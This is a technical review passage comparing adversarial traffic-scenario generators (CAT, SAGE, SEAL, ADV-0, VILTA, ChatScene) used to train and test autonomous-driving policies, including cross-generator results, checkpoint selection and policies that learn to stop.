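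How Challenger generates its scenes explains much of this. The recorded human passes close to the attacker without reacting, and the generator keeps a scene only if that path is safe. A planner that brakes or swerves leaves the one path known to be safe. Some scenes also involve tailgating, and because the other cars do not react, sensible braking could count as a collision from behind. Training on near misses teaches a planner to pass the attacker without reacting, which this test rewards. Xu and colleagues describe the open-loop evaluation as a key limitation.

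Retraining on the attacks hardly changed either planner's collision rate on regular nuScenes driving. SparseDrive's average distance from the human's path rose by about 6 cm, or 10%, which is less than the standard deviation of 7 cm between fine-tuning runs. The three alternatives also increased this distance, by between 4% and 13%, so the attacks may not be the cause. Theocharous and colleagues saw SparseDrive's distance, averaged in the same way, rise much more after their fine-tuning, from 0.61 to 1.09 m. The larger rise could be due to their much larger share of generated scenes or to the candidate manoeuvres they had added.

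The small change in distance makes it unlikely that the retrained planners became safer just by driving more slowly everywhere. If they drove at 9 m/s where the human drove at 10, for example, their plans would fall 1 m behind after one second and 3 m behind after three, an average distance of about 2 m.

But a retrained planner may still brake for a harmless car at a junction, fail to set off again or drive jerkily, and a comparison of separate three-second plans may not reveal these problems. Seyam and colleagues report no closed-loop test of regular driving and no figures for progress or hard braking. Their own results for Challenger are a good reason not to substitute an open-loop score for a closed-loop test.

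### No new attack on the retrained planners

Seyam and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two planners in a single closed-loop simulator, and that every generated scene has just one attacking vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists. But the simulator uses a different renderer from the training videos, and the training scenes come from a separate part of nuScenes, so the planners cannot have succeeded by memorising the test.

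Seyam and colleagues do not report a fresh attack on either retrained planner. NeuroNCAP is no substitute, because its vehicles follow preset courses. A new attack would take little compute by the project's standards. Fine-tuning left perception unchanged, so the existing adapter should still produce suitable features. They could place the retrained planning head behind the adapter and repeat the search in about 30 GPU-hours per planner, plus as much again for a control. They would need rendering only to confirm the attacks on the real planner.

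## CAT: attacks renewed throughout training

Zhang and colleagues developed closed-loop adversarial training (CAT), which generates new attacks against the current version of a policy while the policy is still learning. They trained their policy from scratch with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm, without having it copy a human or an expert. Their experiment tests whether renewing the attacks helps such a policy. They expect imitation-learned planners to benefit too, but did not try fine-tuning one. Unlike the tests of KING, STRIVE and AdvSim, their experiment combined a control trained without attacks with a fresh attack on every finished policy, including the control.

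The policy takes in its own speed and steering, the next two points on its route, and the distances that 72 simulated laser beams measure within 50 m. It outputs steering, throttle and braking. It earns one point for each metre of progress and loses one for a collision and ten for leaving the road. A collision also ends the run, so most of the reward the policy loses is what it could have earned on the rest of the route.

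### The min-max objective

Training aims to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\; J(\pi,f)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $f$ describes how the surrounding traffic moves, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of realistic traffic behaviours, and $J$ is the expected total reward over a run. The inner minimum is the most damaging realistic traffic for a given policy. The outer maximum is the policy that does best against its own worst case. If researchers generate the attacks once and then train on them, they solve the inner problem for one way of driving only. After the policy changes, other traffic may be more dangerous to it. CAT therefore keeps returning to the inner problem, though it only solves it approximately.

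The restriction to $\mathcal{F}$ rules out traffic that no real driver would produce, but it doesn't guarantee that a scenario is solvable, since a realistic manoeuvre can still leave the ego vehicle no way to avoid a collision. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward in an unsolvable scenario is low whatever the policy does, so the policy can't learn which action is better. CAT doesn't filter out such scenarios.

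Mei and colleagues measured how common unsolvable attacks are by having a rule-based expert, which knows the other vehicles' future motion, drive through the generator's candidate attacks. The expert failed in 606 cases, or 4%. The share is probably higher among the attacks CAT uses, because it picks the candidates most likely to cause a collision. Mei and colleagues then fine-tuned the generator to favour solvable attacks, which cut the failures from 606 to 20. A policy trained with this generator collided in 33.3% of attacked test scenes, compared with 35.8% for one trained with the original generator. The spread between training runs was 1.3 to 2 points, so unsolvable attacks seem to do limited harm, if any.

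### Choosing among 32 candidates

CAT takes its scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. Each scene lasts nine seconds and includes two vehicles that the dataset labels as interacting. One becomes the ego vehicle and the other the adversary. CAT keeps the first second of the recording and replaces the adversary's motion in the remaining eight.

DenseTNT, a network that predicts how traffic will move, proposes 32 trajectories for the adversary and gives each a probability $p_i$. CAT also stores the ego vehicle's last five runs in the same scene. It scores each candidate by

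$$S_i = p_i\sum_{j=1}^{5} q_j\,c_{ij}$$

Here $q_j$ is the estimated probability of the ego vehicle's run $j$. If candidate $i$ would hit the ego vehicle in that run, $c_{ij}$ is $0.99^k$, where $k$ is the time step of first contact; otherwise it is zero. Later collisions count less because predictions become less reliable further ahead. At ten steps a second, $c_{ij}$ is 0.82 for a collision after two seconds and 0.61 for one after five. The adversary then follows the trajectory with the highest score.

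Suppose there are only two candidates and the five stored runs have equal weight, 0.2 each. In candidate A, the adversary turns across the junction at an ordinary speed. DenseTNT gives this a probability of 0.30, and it would hit the ego vehicle in one of the five runs, after five seconds. In candidate B, the adversary cuts in sharply. This has a probability of only 0.05 but would hit the ego vehicle in all five runs, after two seconds. The scores are

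$$S_A = 0.30\times 0.2\times 0.61 \approx 0.036, \qquad S_B = 0.05\times 1\times 0.82 \approx 0.041$$

CAT therefore uses the cut-in, although it is only one-sixth as likely as the turn. If the policy learns to leave more room, so that the cut-in would hit it in only one of its next five runs, the cut-in's score falls to 0.008. CAT then switches to the turn if the turn would still hit the policy in one of those runs. With a training set fixed in advance, the policy would keep training on the cut-in.

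The selection does not account for how the ego vehicle will react to the new attack. In principle, the middle factor should be the probability of an ego trajectory given the adversary's motion, but the stored runs took place in other traffic. KING's shortcut has a similar limitation. CAT also renews attacks only between runs, so once a run starts, the adversary follows its trajectory regardless of what the ego vehicle does.

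### Why seconds per scene make renewal affordable

Training already produces the stored runs, so an attack needs only the predictor's proposals and 160 checks for overlap between trajectories. It therefore takes about 3.3 seconds per scene, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 153 seconds for STRIVE's gradient-based search.

At that speed, STRIVE would take about 21 hours on 500 scenes, which is acceptable for a one-time job. Reinforcement learning needs far more runs. Mei and colleagues trained for a million time steps, or at least 11,000 runs of up to nine seconds each. Generating 10,000 attacks would take about nine hours with CAT and nearly 18 days with STRIVE.

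CAT was faster than STRIVE, and its attacks were at least as effective. Across 100 test scenes, CAT caused a previously trained reinforcement-learning policy to collide in 69%, compared with 66% for STRIVE. Against a rule-based car-following controller, the rates were 86% for CAT and 82% for STRIVE.

Renewing the attacks during training would take more work for an imitation-learned planner, because each new attack needs a new expert label. A camera-based planner would also need newly rendered images.

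### Fixed and renewed attacks compared

Zhang and colleagues trained the same type of policy in four ways on 400 scenes and tested each version on another 100. The control trained only on log replay. The second version trained on attacks generated in advance against the human driver's recorded path. The third trained on rule-based attacks, which move the adversary along a smooth curve through points on the ego vehicle's route. The fourth trained with CAT. For the attacked test, they used CAT to generate new attacks against each trained policy.

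| Training scenes | Collisions, log replay | Collisions, fresh CAT attacks | Route completion, log replay | Route completion, fresh CAT attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only (control) | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Attacks fixed in advance | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% | 63.5% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% | 56.7% |
| Renewed attacks (CAT) | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% | 67.6% |

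Renewing the attacks throughout training lowered the collision rate under attack by 15.2 percentage points relative to the control, or about 15 of the 100 scenes. That difference is 2.3 standard errors if we treat the results as independent samples. The 6.5-point drop on log replay is about 1.2 standard errors, and log replay is itself a limited test.

Renewing the attacks during training lowered collisions under attack by 8.8 points more than fixed attacks did, but timing was not the only difference between the two versions. The fixed attacks targeted a human's driving, while CAT targeted the policy's own. The policy trained with CAT could also meet many different attacks in the same scene. Some of the benefit may therefore come from variety, in which case it would appear even if CAT picked one of the 32 candidates at random each time. Zhang and colleagues did not test random selection or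 a fixed set of attacks aimed at an early version of the policy.

The policy trained on rule-based attacks did almost as well on collisions as the one trained with CAT, even though it had never trained on CAT's attacks. But its route completion on log replay was 10.5 points below the control's. Since a collision ends a run, fewer collisions should have raised completion, so the policy must have stopped, crawled or left the road more often. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to overcautious driving. Dividing each collision rate by route completion gives a rough number of collisions per full route driven. On log replay this is 0.27 for the control, 0.25 for both fixed and rule-based attacks, and 0.19 for CAT, so by this measure the rule-based attacks were no better than the fixed ones.

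The control and the policy trained on fixed attacks have the same reported route completion under attack, 63.48% with a spread of 1.46 points, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

### Repeat experiments and runs that leave the road

Other researchers have since compared CAT with training on recorded traffic. Mei and colleagues used TD3 again. *SEAL* (2024) used ReSkill, a reinforcement-learning method that combines short driving skills. *LLM-attacker* (2025), an earlier paper from Mei's group, kept TD3 and CAT's way of choosing trajectories but had a language model write the rule for choosing which vehicle attacks. Each test set contained 98 to 100 scenes from the Waymo dataset.

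| Experiment | Collisions, log replay | Collisions, fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 19.9% → 13.4% | 43.3% → 28.2% |
| Mei and colleagues | 18.7% → 16.0% | 40.3% → 35.8% |
| *SEAL* | 21% → 15% | 46% → 32% |
| *LLM-attacker*, one attacker | 22.6% → 13.3% | 40.3% → 22.8% |

Collisions fell in every experiment, but the reduction under attack ranged from 4.5 to 17.5 points. In the Mei and *SEAL* experiments, CAT was the competing method, so the researchers had less reason to tune it well. Training length may also have differed. Zhang and colleagues list "10E6" steps, which, taken literally, is ten times as many as Mei and colleagues used.

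*SEAL* also counts how often the ego vehicle crossed the edge of the road or a yellow median, which the original results leave out. Under CAT's attacks, the ReSkill policy did so in 22% of runs before CAT training and 40% after, while the share of runs that reached the goal stayed at 32%. In effect, the policy had replaced collisions with leaving the road. On log replay, it left the road in 36% of runs after training, up from 28%, and its success rate rose only from 48% to 50%.

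The original TD3 policy probably did better than that under attack, because its route completion rose by 4 points. On log replay, however, its collision rate fell by a third while its route completion stayed the same, so some runs that no longer ended in a collision may have ended off the road or made slower progress.

Renewing the attacks throughout training does not prevent this kind of damage. *LLM-attacker* also reports a version in which a formula chooses two attackers based on how dangerous each vehicle's motion is. The attacks adapted to the policy as in CAT, but route completion on log replay was 61.9%, compared with 74.5% after training on recorded traffic alone. When the language model's rule chose the two attackers, route completion was 75.4% and collisions fell to 8.8%. Results for the danger formula varied widely over three training runs, but the choice of attacker seems to matter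 as well as the timing of the attack.

### What counts as fresh

CAT generates the test attacks after training and separately for each policy, which removes the main weakness of KING's held-out test.

The generator, however, is the same as in training. DenseTNT's weights do not change, its proposals again form the pool of 32 candidates, and the scoring rule is the same. The scenes are new, but the attacks probably use the same types of manoeuvre. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, a 2026 paper whose own method also trains the attacker, similarly describes CAT as selecting attacks against the latest policy without updating the generator.

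The policy trained with CAT had therefore practised against the test's generator, while the control had not. The rule-based result suggests that this practice isn't the whole explanation, since that policy collided much less than the control without it. Tests with other generators examine this more directly.

The test attack could also have been stronger. Zhang and colleagues used one recorded run of the finished policy to choose each attack, but five during training. In their separate comparison of generators, using five runs raised the attack success rate from 62% to 69% against the reinforcement-learning policy and from 71% to 86% against the car-following controller. An attacker could try again after seeing how the policy reacts. Even with the single-run attack, the policy trained with CAT collided in more than a quarter of the scenes.

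### VILTA: a vision-language model edits the attack

*VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) replaced the fixed pool of candidates with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that takes images and text. It too trained a policy by reinforcement learning, using the soft actor-critic algorithm in CARLA's Town 2.

During training, VILTA selects the vehicle nearest the ego vehicle and assigns it a dangerous manoeuvre based on its position. For example, a car ahead in the same lane brakes suddenly, and one in the next lane cuts in. A simple motion model draws an ordinary path. Gemini receives this path with an overhead image of the scene and edits the waypoints to create a conflict. VILTA then smooths the edited path, and a controller drives the selected vehicle along it. Having Gemini write paths from scratch worked less well because they came no closer to the ego vehicle than the ordinary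 ones.

In the CARLA experiments, Chen and colleagues did not train the same policy without attacks, so there is no true before-and-after comparison. They instead compared the attack-trained policy with VLM-RL, a policy whose reward comes partly from a vision-language model, and with their own version of CAT. The table shows average collision rates under VILTA's attacks and in CARLA's ordinary traffic. The published paper covers Towns 1 to 3, and the supplement adds Towns 4 and 5.

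| Policy | Attacks, Towns 1–3 | Attacks, Towns 1–5 | Ordinary traffic, Towns 1–3 | Ordinary traffic, Towns 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RL | 48% | 45% | 25% | 27% |
| CAT, rebuilt for CARLA | 57% | 45% | 29% | 20% |
| VILTA | 34% | 35% | 21% | 21% |

VILTA had the fewest collisions under attack, but the attacks came from its own generator. The rebuilt CAT predicted only two seconds ahead, while the original predicted eight, so the rebuilt version's attacks may have been much weaker. Across all five towns, CAT did as well as VILTA in ordinary traffic. The rates are consistent with ten test drives for each of three training runs, or 30 drives per town, so they could vary a lot by chance.

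The reward may explain some of VILTA's advantage over VLM-RL. Chen and colleagues added a term that rewards keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. In Town 2, VILTA collided in 50% of attacked drives with this term and 60% without it, while VLM-RL collided in 57%.

More frequent attacks did not make the policy safer either. The collision rate under attack in Town 2 was 50% with one attacked scene for every two ordinary ones, and between 27% and 30% with one for every four, eight or sixteen. The comparison did not include a version trained without attacks, so it is unclear how much even the rare attacks helped.

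A smaller experiment on nuScenes recordings comes closer to a before-and-after test. Chen and colleagues trained a policy with PPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, with and without VILTA's attacks. Training with the attacks lowered the collision rate from 38% to 34% under attack and from 6% to 5% in the recorded traffic. The share of attacked runs that left the road fell much more, from 17% to 1%. But a policy trained with behaviour cloning and then PPO, without attacks, got most of the same benefit, with 36% collisions and 2% of runs off the road.

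A policy trained only by behaviour cloning had a collision rate of 1% in recorded traffic and 38% under attack. Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune that policy on the attacks, although that experiment would have applied most directly to imitation-learned planners.

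## Testing retrained policies on other scenario generators

Zhang and colleagues used CAT for both training and testing. Three later studies trained policies on one generator's attacks and also tested them on other generators' attacks. All three trained these policies with reinforcement learning, so the results are only indirect evidence about planners trained by imitation.

### Overfitting to scenes, to a style of attack and to one planner

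A planner overfits to particular scenes if it learns what to do at one junction with one arrangement of cars. Researchers can detect this by running the same generator on new scenes. Guo and colleagues ran this test on the lane-graph planner, which improved much less on new scenes than on the scenes it was tuned on.

A planner can also overfit to one generator's style of attack. If the generator mostly produces cut-ins, the planner may learn to brake for cars that drift towards its lane but still fail to yield to a car that runs a junction. To detect this, researchers need to test the planner against another generator's attacks in new scenes. They also need to run both generators against a control planner, because one generator may be stronger than the other.

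Training scenes can also fit one planner's weaknesses so closely that they barely help another planner. Seyam and colleagues tested for this by training SparseDrive on scenes generated against DiffusionDrive, and DiffusionDrive on scenes generated against SparseDrive.

The same problem can arise between versions of one policy. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* introduces ADV-0, which fine-tunes the attack generator while the driving policy learns. It also tests a variant that fine-tunes the generator once, against the initial policy, and then leaves it unchanged. Policies trained this way crashed in 37.8% of test runs, averaged over five kinds of traffic. The rate was 34.4% after training on recorded traffic alone and 25.5% when the generator kept adapting.

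An attack that works on several planners may still be poor training material for some of them. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers trained by reinforcement learning as closely tied to one driving policy and often harmless to others. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a learned attacker that stayed effective when the planner was changed. Its attribution rate, which relies on a reference model to assign responsibility, was 87.8% with a simpler version of the original planner and 86.0% with a planner of a different design. Neither planner trained on the attacks, so the result doesn't show whether both would have learned from them.

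### SAGE's cross-test

Nie and colleagues built the SAGE generator from DenseTNT, the traffic predictor that CAT uses. They fine-tuned two copies of it on pairs of trajectories, teaching each copy to prefer one trajectory in each pair. The preference score for the aggressive copy put a weight of 0.9 on hitting or nearly hitting the ego vehicle and 0.1 on realistic motion, and the score for the realistic copy swapped these weights. Both copies learned to prefer any trajectory that obeyed the map to any that crossed a solid line or hit an object.

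SAGE then mixes the parameters of the two networks:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{real} + \lambda\,\theta_{adv}$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 makes the attacks more aggressive without further training. Against a policy trained on recorded traffic, the attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time at the mildest setting, 13.7% at the middle one and 28.4% at the strongest, close to CAT's 30.3%.

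In the cross-test, Nie and colleagues trained policies with TD3 on 300 Waymo scenes and tested them on 70 others. The rule-based attacks are the same kind as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Each cell gives the collision rate, with route completion in brackets.

| Training scenes | SAGE attacks | CAT attacks | Rule-based attacks | Log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only (control) | 44% (62%) | 45.4% (66.5%) | 46.1% (64.2%) | 23% (72%) |
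| SAGE attacks | 31% (69%) | 30.7% (67.8%) | 33.4% (65.5%) | 16% (77%) |
| CAT attacks | 37% (58%) | 29.8% (66.0%) | 38.9% (63.3%) | 18% (67%) |
| Rule-based attacks | 33% (50%) | 34.8% (56.9%) | 29.3% (55.6%) | 13% (63%) |

Nie and colleagues conclude that a policy tends to have the fewest collisions on attacks from the generator it was trained on. In the table, the policy trained on each kind of attack does have the lowest collision rate against it. But the leads are small, at less than one of the 70 scenes for CAT, between one and two for SAGE, and about three for the rule-based attacks.

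The specialisation is clearer in the improvement over the control. Write $c_{ij}$ for the collision rate of a policy trained on generator $i$ and attacked by generator $j$, and $c_{0j}$ for the control's rate under the same attacks. The gain from training is

$$g_{ij} = c_{0j} - c_{ij}$$

The policy trained on CAT's attacks gained 15.6 percentage points against CAT but only about 7 against each of the other two generators. The policy trained on rule-based attacks gained 16.8 points against those attacks and about 11 against the others. The policy trained with SAGE gained 13.0 points against SAGE's attacks, 14.7 against CAT's and 12.7 against the rule-based ones, so its improvement transferred almost completely.

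The rule-based result is harder to interpret because the policy trained on rule-based attacks drove slowly. Under SAGE's attacks, its average speed was about a third below the control's, and it completed less of its route in every test. Per full route driven, it had about 0.53 collisions under rule-based attacks, compared with 0.51 for the SAGE-trained policy and 0.61 for the CAT-trained one, so its lead over the SAGE-trained policy disappears. Under CAT's attacks, the CAT-trained policy did better than the rule-trained one, with 0.45 collisions per full route against 0.61.

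### ADV-0's matrix points the other way

The ADV-0 paper reports a larger cross-test, with 400 training scenes and 100 test scenes. Each row below averages 30 policies, trained with six reinforcement-learning algorithms and five random seeds per algorithm. The heuristic attacks are the same kind of rule-based attack that Nie and colleagues used. SAGE is used only for testing.

| Training scenes | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Heuristic attacks | Log replay |
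|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only (control) | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% | 20.9% |
| Heuristic attacks | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% | 20.1% |
| CAT attacks | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 18.3% |
| ADV-0, generator fixed | 31.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 16.7% |
| ADV-0, generator adapting | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% | 15.9% |

CAT training lowered the crash rate by 5.5 points on CAT's own attacks, 4.2 on ADV-0's, 3.2 on SAGE's and 4.9 on the heuristic ones. On average, about three quarters of the gain transferred to the other generators. The policy trained on heuristic attacks crashed slightly less often on CAT's attacks than the CAT-trained policy did, so CAT training gave no clear advantage there.

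The crash rates do not support the accompanying text's claim that the competing methods often do well against their own attacks and get worse on unfamiliar ones. The CAT-trained policy crashed more often under CAT's attacks than under SAGE's or the heuristic ones. Of the attacks, the heuristic ones did give the heuristic-trained policy its lowest crash rate, but the same was true of every other policy in the table, including the control.

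### Why the two matrices might disagree

Both studies trained one policy on CAT's attacks and another on rule-based attacks. In Nie and colleagues' test, the CAT-trained policy beat the rule-trained one by 5.0 points on CAT's attacks and lost to it by 9.6 on rule-based attacks. In ADV-0's matrix, the CAT-trained policy did 0.2 points worse than the rule-trained one on CAT's attacks and 1.8 points better on rule-based attacks, so each policy did slightly better on the attacks the other had trained on.

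The choice of learning algorithm doesn't explain the disagreement. Nie and colleagues used TD3, and ADV-0's results for TD3 alone differ even more from theirs. With TD3, ADV-0's CAT-trained policy did 2.3 points worse than its heuristic-trained policy on CAT's attacks and 6.8 points better on heuristic attacks. Of the six algorithms, only GRPO reproduced the pattern of each policy doing better on the kind of attack it was trained on.

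Chance may account for much of Nie and colleagues' result. With 70 test scenes, each collision rate has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, and the comparison between CAT and rule-based training combines four such rates. Using the same scenes for all the policies reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but the result could still be much weaker on another 70 scenes.

Supposedly similar training also produced different driving styles in the two studies. CAT training lowered route completion on log replay from 72% to 67% in Nie and colleagues' test, but raised it from 69.2% to 72.0% in ADV-0's. This may be partly because ADV-0 tested the version of each policy that scored best in validation, which could have excluded versions that overfitted late in training. ADV-0 also gave every adversarial training method the same schedule of attack frequency and intensity.

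Another source of doubt is that the rule-based attacks in the cross-tests may have been weaker than the usual version. In a separate comparison of generators, Nie and colleagues found that rule-based attacks hit a policy trained on recorded traffic in 65.6% of scenes, about twice as often as CAT's did. In their cross-test, however, the control crashed about equally often under both kinds of attack. The ADV-0 paper has the same discrepancy, and neither paper explains it.

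### SEAL: fewer collisions but more runs off the road

*SEAL* criticises testing a policy only on the generator it trained with, and cites the CAT, KING and AdvSim experiments as examples. Its cross-test is comparable to the other two cross-tests, although its policies were trained with ReSkill.

SEAL, the generator, also starts with 32 paths proposed by DenseTNT. It looks for an adversary that either comes close to the ego vehicle or forces it to drive differently. If $d_t$ is the distance between the two vehicles in metres at time $t$, and $e_t$ is how far the ego vehicle is from its position at that time in the previous run, the two scores are

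$$f_{coll} = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{8}\min_t d_t\Big), \qquad f_{diff} = 1-\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{8}\sum_t e_t\Big)$$

A network predicts the sum of these scores for each path, and SEAL picks the path with the highest predicted sum. Taken literally, the second score saturates quickly. An average shift of only 30 cm over 80 time steps gives 0.95, so the score barely distinguishes a small correction from an emergency swerve.

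SEAL's adversary follows the chosen path at first. Shortly before the expected conflict, it switches to a learned policy that reacts to the ego vehicle, whereas CAT's adversary follows its path to the end. The ego vehicle is therefore less likely to escape SEAL's attacks by lucky timing.

The third generator in the test, GOOSE, uses reinforcement learning to change the other car's recorded path. Each cell below gives the share of runs that ended in a collision, then the share in which the ego vehicle left the road or crossed a yellow median. The figures are medians over four training runs.

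| Training scenes | GOOSE attacks | CAT attacks | SEAL attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only (control) | 37% / 23% | 46% / 22% | 50% / 21% |
| GOOSE attacks | 35% / 30% | 47% / 31% | 46% / 27% |
| CAT attacks | 27% / 39% | 32% / 40% | 34% / 36% |
| SEAL attacks | 27% / 27% | 32% / 24% | 36% / 25% |

These results agree with ADV-0's on collisions. Training on CAT gained 14 points on CAT's attacks, 10 on GOOSE's and 16 on SEAL's. No policy had a clear advantage on attacks from the generator it was trained on, and the CAT-trained policy did slightly better than the SEAL-trained one on SEAL's attacks.

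However, CAT training made the policy leave the road more often under GOOSE's and SEAL's attacks, as it had under CAT's own. The CAT-trained policy reached its goal in 35% of runs under GOOSE's attacks, compared with 41% for the control, and in 31% under SEAL's, compared with 33%. SEAL training raised the success rate by 3 percentage points under GOOSE's attacks, 10 under CAT's and 5 under SEAL's own.

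Nie and colleagues' results also show that training can reduce collisions without lowering the overall cost, which counts collisions and departures from the road together. Under SAGE's attacks, this cost was 0.68 for the control, 0.70 after CAT training and 0.72 after rule-based training, even though both kinds of training had reduced collisions. Only SAGE training lowered it, to 0.61. In ADV-0's matrix, however, CAT training reduced both crashes and the overall safety cost under every kind of attack, so fewer collisions need not come with a higher cost.

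### SAGE's gradual schedule

SAGE training starts with few, relatively mild attacks. The chance of an attack in each run rises from 10% to 90% by the halfway point, and the weight on hitting the ego vehicle rises from 0.5 to 1.0 throughout training. Nie and colleagues introduced this schedule because frequent, aggressive attacks can destabilise a policy that has barely learned to drive, or make it drive worse in ordinary traffic.

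They suggest that the schedule also explains why their policy held up against other generators, but they didn't test this. Their ablations each change one part of the generator, for example by dropping the map rule or the realism penalty, or by changing how the generator learns from ranked pairs. No ablation trains a driving policy on full-strength SAGE attacks from the beginning.

SAGE's attacking cars also cross lines less than CAT's. At full strength against a replayed human driver, SAGE's line-crossing penalty was 1.08, compared with 9.08 for CAT. Training against cars that mostly stay in legal lanes may teach a policy responses that are useful against many attackers, whether or not the attacks strengthen gradually.

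*SEAL* includes a version trained without its schedule, which changes only how often attacks occur. The full method did better in all five test settings, which is some evidence that gradual exposure helps. This comparison doesn't test a gradual increase in attack strength, and CAT's original training also made attacks more frequent over time. ADV-0's matrix can't settle the question either, because it excludes SAGE as a training method due to SAGE's extra schedule.

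### How different the generators are

All three studies used Waymo recordings in the MetaDrive simulator, and their scenes came largely from the same set of 500. Each attack involves one adversarial vehicle. CAT, SAGE, SEAL and ADV-0 take their candidate paths from either the original DenseTNT or a fine-tuned version. ADV-0 with a fixed generator chooses from the same kind of pool as CAT and differs mainly in how it scores the candidates. A policy's success against another generator in this group is therefore weak evidence of general robustness.

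Unlike CAT, the rule-based attacks and GOOSE do not use DenseTNT, so they are a harder test for a policy trained on CAT's attacks. Under rule-based attacks, a CAT-trained policy kept 7.2 points of its 15.6-point gain in Nie and colleagues' study and 4.9 of 5.5 points in the ADV-0 study. Under GOOSE's attacks, it kept 10 of 14 points. CAT training therefore also helps against attacks that do not use DenseTNT, but the share of the gain that transfers could be anywhere from under half to nearly all.

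An imitation-learned planner copies a particular escape maneuver, so its gains could transfer differently from those of the policies in the matrices. The ADV-0 paper reports one intermediate case, PlanTF, which learned by imitation and was then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. Its crash rate fell by 12.7 percentage points on ADV-0's attacks and by 10 to 11 points on each of the other three kinds of attack, but there was no matched control.

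Zeng and colleagues' test of Diffusion Planner is more direct, because that planner did learn by copying labels. When trained with the longer-headway label, it gained almost as much over the matched control on the second generator as on the one used for training. Part of that gain may come simply from keeping a longer distance, which helps against many kinds of attack.

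## SafeBench: fine-tuned policies that avoid crashes by stopping

In *SEAL*'s tests, training on CAT's attacks replaced some collisions with departures from the road. A policy can also avoid collisions by stopping, and researchers saw this problem on SafeBench, a test platform built on CARLA. SafeBench has eight traffic situations, such as an obstacle on a straight road, a car running a red light and an unprotected left turn, with ten routes for each. In *ChatScene*, Zhang, Xu and Li (2024) fine-tuned a driving policy on generated attacks in SafeBench, and two later papers followed most of their procedure. All three papers report very low collision rates after fine-tuning, but none reports how much of the route the policy then completed.

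The policy learned to drive with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning method, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about imitation-learned planners. Its only inputs are the distance to the next waypoint, its forward speed, its turning speed and whether a vehicle is ahead.

### ChatScene's fine-tuning procedure

ChatScene uses GPT-4 to write five descriptions of an attack for each traffic situation. In one, a pedestrian hidden behind a bus stop runs into the road and stops in front of the ego vehicle. The system assembles a simulator script from ready-made code snippets that match the description, then runs it 50 times on each route with different speeds and trigger distances. Every ten runs, it narrows the ranges around the values that caused collisions. Zhang, Xu and Li keep the two worst collisions for each script and route, which gives 100 scenes per situation.

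They then fine-tune the policy that crashes in these runs. They train on the scenes from eight routes and test on scenes from the other two, adding scenes from four older generators to the test set. They fine-tune a separate copy of the policy for each traffic situation, so the results are for eight specialized policies, each tested only on its own situation.

Fine-tuning lasts 500 epochs, each a single simulated run, so each of the 80 training scenes comes up about six times. SAC learns from stored experience, which Zhang, Xu and Li split into a buffer of 20,000 samples without a collision and a buffer of 200 collision samples. They draw 80% of each training batch from the larger buffer and 20% from the smaller one. When both are full, they draw each collision sample 25 times as often as each non-collision sample. Once the policy rarely crashes, few new collisions replace the old ones, so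 it keeps training on crashes from its earlier versions.

### Why stopping can pay

Zhang, Xu and Li found that the policy adopted a "stopping strategy" if training went on too long. They don't explain why, but a simple calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose a policy earns one point per metre and loses 100 points in a crash. It has 60 m left to drive, and an attack may come at a junction 20 m ahead. Stopping at the junction earns 20 points. Driving on earns 60 points if the policy gets through and a net −80 if it crashes at the junction. With crash probability $q$, the expected total for driving on is

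$$60(1-q) - 80q = 60 - 140q$$

This beats stopping only if $q$ is below about 29%. The original policy crashed in 55.9% of ChatScene's test scenes, so with these rewards it would earn more by stopping until it had learned to avoid about half of those crashes. Every fine-tuning scene contains an attack, so the policy is never trained on clear roads, where stopping would only lower its reward.

Unsolvable scenarios can make stopping the better choice even for a skilled policy. Suppose the policy has learned to escape every attack that leaves a way through the junction, but 30% of attacks leave none. Driving on would earn 60 points if every attack were solvable. If the policy can't tell in advance which attacks are unsolvable, driving on earns 18 points on average, still less than stopping. A policy that receives only four numbers as input will often be unable to make that distinction.

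Slowing down can improve a policy's return even if it only delays an unavoidable crash, because reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later rewards. With ChatScene's discount of 0.99 per step, a 100-point penalty counts as 82 points after 20 steps and 55 after 60.

Some of ChatScene's attacks also depend on the ego vehicle coming close. In a published example, the car ahead brakes only when the ego vehicle is within a set distance of at most 20 m. An ego vehicle that stops further back never triggers the attack.

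### Choosing a checkpoint before the car stops

To avoid selecting a policy that prevents crashes by stopping, Zhang, Xu and Li evaluate a saved copy of the policy (a checkpoint) every 50 epochs, starting around epoch 100. They report the checkpoint with the lowest collision rate among those with a route completion above 0.3. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses the same rule.

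Neither paper describes a validation set for choosing the checkpoint. Routes 1 to 8 are for training and routes 9 and 10 are for testing, and Zhang, Xu and Li say they report "the optimal performance" from their periodic evaluations. They therefore almost certainly chose the checkpoint using the test scenes, and Ruan and colleagues seem to have done the same.

Picking the lowest of several readings makes a policy look safer than it is. Suppose nine checkpoints all have a true collision rate of 30%, and each is measured on 100 independent runs. The standard error of one reading is

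$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{100}} \approx 4.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

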